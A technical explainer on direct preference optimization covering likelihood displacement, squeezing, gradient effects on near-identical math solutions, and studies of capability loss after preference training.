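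For full responses, the evidence favors the prediction that the most likely tokens gain probability, as they did in Ren and Sutherland's experiment. Tajwar and colleagues had also argued that a negative gradient mainly raises the probability of responses that were already the most likely. Neither group checked whether the tokens that gained also aligned with the embedding updates. To decide between the two predictions, researchers could rank all tokens at the same positions, once by initial probability and once by alignment, then test which ranking better predicts the gains.

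The pace at which preferred responses lose probability does not show which explanation is right. Ren expects squeezing to grow stronger as DPO makes the rejected response less likely. In the four-token example, however, reducing the rejected token's probability from 0.01 to 0.0001 strengthens the downward push on the 0.20 token by only about 3%, so most of any increase must come from the whole distribution becoming more peaked. Pipano and colleagues found that 99.63% of the preferred responses that fell in the first epoch of DPO kept falling in each of the next three. But a steady push would have the same result, since the coefficient $c$ hardly shrinks at $\beta = 0.01$.

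### Two solutions that differ in one sign

In reasoning problems, a preferred and a rejected solution may be almost identical. Consider the equation $7 - (x - 2) = 4$. The preferred solution removes the brackets correctly, while the rejected one gets a sign wrong:

| Part of the solution | Preferred | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Shared beginning | 7 − x | 7 − x |
| Differing sign | + | − |
| Rest of the solution | 2 = 4, so 9 − x = 4 and x = 5 | 2 = 4, so 5 − x = 4 and x = 1 |

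Where the preferred and rejected responses begin with the same tokens, the contexts are also the same, so the positive and negative gradients for those tokens cancel exactly. Their probabilities can still change, because updates from other tokens alter the same model parameters.

At the sign where the two responses differ, squeezing cancels and the push on the logits favors the plus sign. Movement of the hidden embedding could lower the plus sign's probability, but only if a third token is plausible. When the two signs have nearly all the probability, $W_+ - \bar W$ equals $p_-(W_+ - W_-)$, so the embedding term in Razin and colleagues' formula becomes $p_-\lVert W_+ - W_-\rVert^2$, which cannot be negative. Both mechanisms therefore predict that the correct sign gains probability.

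Any fall in the preferred solution's probability must come from the tokens after the sign. If we count each number, symbol, comma and word as one token, 12 of the 14 remaining tokens are the same in both solutions, but their contexts differ. Suppose the correct sign has probability 0.8 and the wrong one 0.2. With fixed embeddings, the correct sign's log-probability rises by 0.4 in units of $\eta c\lVert h\rVert^2$. If each shared token has probability 0.9 after the correct sign and 0.7 after the wrong one, and updates carry over fully between the two contexts, each shared token's log-probability in the preferred solution falls by 0.04. The total fall is 0.48, which is more than the sign's gain, so the preferred solution becomes less likely.

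If the shared tokens instead have probabilities of 0.99 and 0.97, they lose only about 0.005 in total, and the preferred solution gains. The gradient inner product condition therefore predicts displacement if a mistake makes the model much less certain about the following steps, but little displacement at first if the model continues its wrong calculation just as confidently.

The squeezing explanation predicts a delayed effect. The tokens after the wrong sign are likely at first, so lowering their probability spreads it over the alternatives. Further updates concentrate probability on the top token only after repeated updates have made these tokens unlikely enough. Whether this lowers the preferred solution's probability depends on how much the updates affect predictions in that solution's contexts and on which tokens the model favors there.

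The original CHES score would not rank this pair highly. The score is $\langle S^+, S^- - S^+\rangle$, where $S^+$ and $S^-$ are the sums of the hidden embeddings of the preferred and rejected responses. It is close to zero for two nearly identical solutions of the same length, while pairs with much longer rejected responses usually score far higher. The length-normalized score is also close to zero for this pair, but most pairs with different content score below zero under this version, so the pair would rank near the top.

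The solutions reach different results, 9 and 5, and lowering the probability of "5" in the rejected solution also raises the probability of "9" in the preferred one. But 5 is the correct result of $7 - 2$, so the update makes a valid calculation less likely because of an earlier mistake. If this carries over to problems in which $7 - x - 2$ is the correct expression, the model can become worse at arithmetic. Likelihood displacement does not capture this problem, since the preferred solution becomes more likely.

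DPO can sometimes locate an error more precisely than this example suggests. Rafailov and colleagues took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and changed the salary and the position. For each token in both versions, they compared the log-probability under a DPO model with that under the reference model. The two false statements stood out, while most other tokens received similar values in both versions. They illustrated this on only a few summaries, and they measured how a trained model scores an error, which doesn't show what training on that pair would do.

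Real solutions rarely share an exact beginning and differ in only one symbol. In *ChainPrune*, Pan, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that equivalent reasoning steps often occur in both preferred and rejected solutions, usually at similar positions. The text before these steps differs, so their gradients do not cancel exactly. The rejected solution in each *ChainPrune* pair is also longer, and in some pairs it is correct but inefficient. Citing gradient entanglement, they added an SFT term to DPO to keep preferred solutions likely. Their 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 54.8% to 58.3%, and its correct solutions became shorter. The model therefore improved despite the many valid steps in rejected solutions, when the loss also rewarded the preferred solutions.

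A full mathematical solution can have many correct wordings, so the preferred one can lose probability without the answer becoming wrong. Razin and colleagues argue that almost any displacement is catastrophic in mathematics because few responses are correct, which is true for short final answers. The preferred solution above could lose probability because the model now favors "therefore" over "so", which leaves the answer correct, or because it favors another number over "9", which makes the answer wrong. The total log-probability of the preferred solution does not distinguish between these cases.

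### Capability loss with stable preferred responses

*The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (Yuan, November 2026) suggests that DPO can do harm even when the preferred responses stay likely, so displacement may not cause all of the harm. Yuan trained Qwen3.5-4B with an SFT term and a version of DPO that averages log-probabilities over tokens. Most of the 549 training pairs contrasted long analyses of financial filings with shortened versions that lacked figures and dates. The others contrasted correct tool calls with calls to the wrong tool.

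Across eight training runs, the log-probability of rejected responses fell by an average of 14.2 per token, which makes a typical token about 1.5 million times less likely. The log-probability of preferred responses rose by 0.05 per token. More than 96% of the margin between them came from the fall in rejected responses.

Yuan tested the model on three other sets of problems from the same domain, with 160 problems in each. The last column of the table gives the change in the log-probability of the correct answer, per token:

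| Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extract a company, section and date | 97.5% | 97.0% | −0.15 |
| Write a tool call | 98.8% | 95.2% | −1.04 |
| Choose one of five labels | 93.8% | 63.6% | −1.47 |

Accuracy fell sharply on one task even though the preferred training responses did not become less likely, so displacement, as Razin and colleagues define it, is not necessary for capability loss. Correct answers outside the preference data did become less likely, but the definition does not cover those answers.

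The size of that fall in probability was a poor predictor of how much accuracy dropped. Correct tool calls lost nearly as much probability per token as correct labels, but accuracy on tool calls dropped by only 3.5 percentage points. In the extraction task, incorrect answers of the right form lost two to three times as much probability as correct ones, so the correct answers remained more probable.

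The labeling errors are hard to attribute to squeezing within the test contexts, because the model always chose its most likely token and squeezing makes that token even more likely. For squeezing to cause the errors, updates from the financial analyses would have to carry over to the test contexts and favor other tokens there. Some errors resemble this effect. Partway through training, almost 20% of the outputs were invented labels such as "TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2". These later became less common, while valid but wrong labels became more common.

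Accuracy on labels also fell early. It was already down 8.6 points after 20 of the 180 training steps, when the log-probability of rejected responses had fallen by only about 1.5 per token. Yuan notes that using a constant learning rate without warmup may have contributed.

The measured change in preferred responses depends on whether the base model's weights are rounded. They were rounded to four bits during training, and on that model the log-probability of rejected responses fell by 14.2 per token, while that of preferred responses rose slightly. When Yuan loaded the trained weights onto the unrounded model, rejected responses had fallen by about 5.9 per token and preferred responses by 0.03. Over a 250-token answer, a fall of 0.03 per token adds up to about 7, more than half the drop of 11.9 for whole responses on Pythia-410M. The accuracy tests, however, used the rounded model.

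The study cannot show that the push against rejected responses caused the loss, because both DPO and the SFT term also pushed the model towards the preferred ones. More than two passes over long analyses could alone make a model worse at producing short labels. Yuan names a run without the SFT term as the missing control. A run with only the SFT term would show whether the damage depends on the rejected responses.
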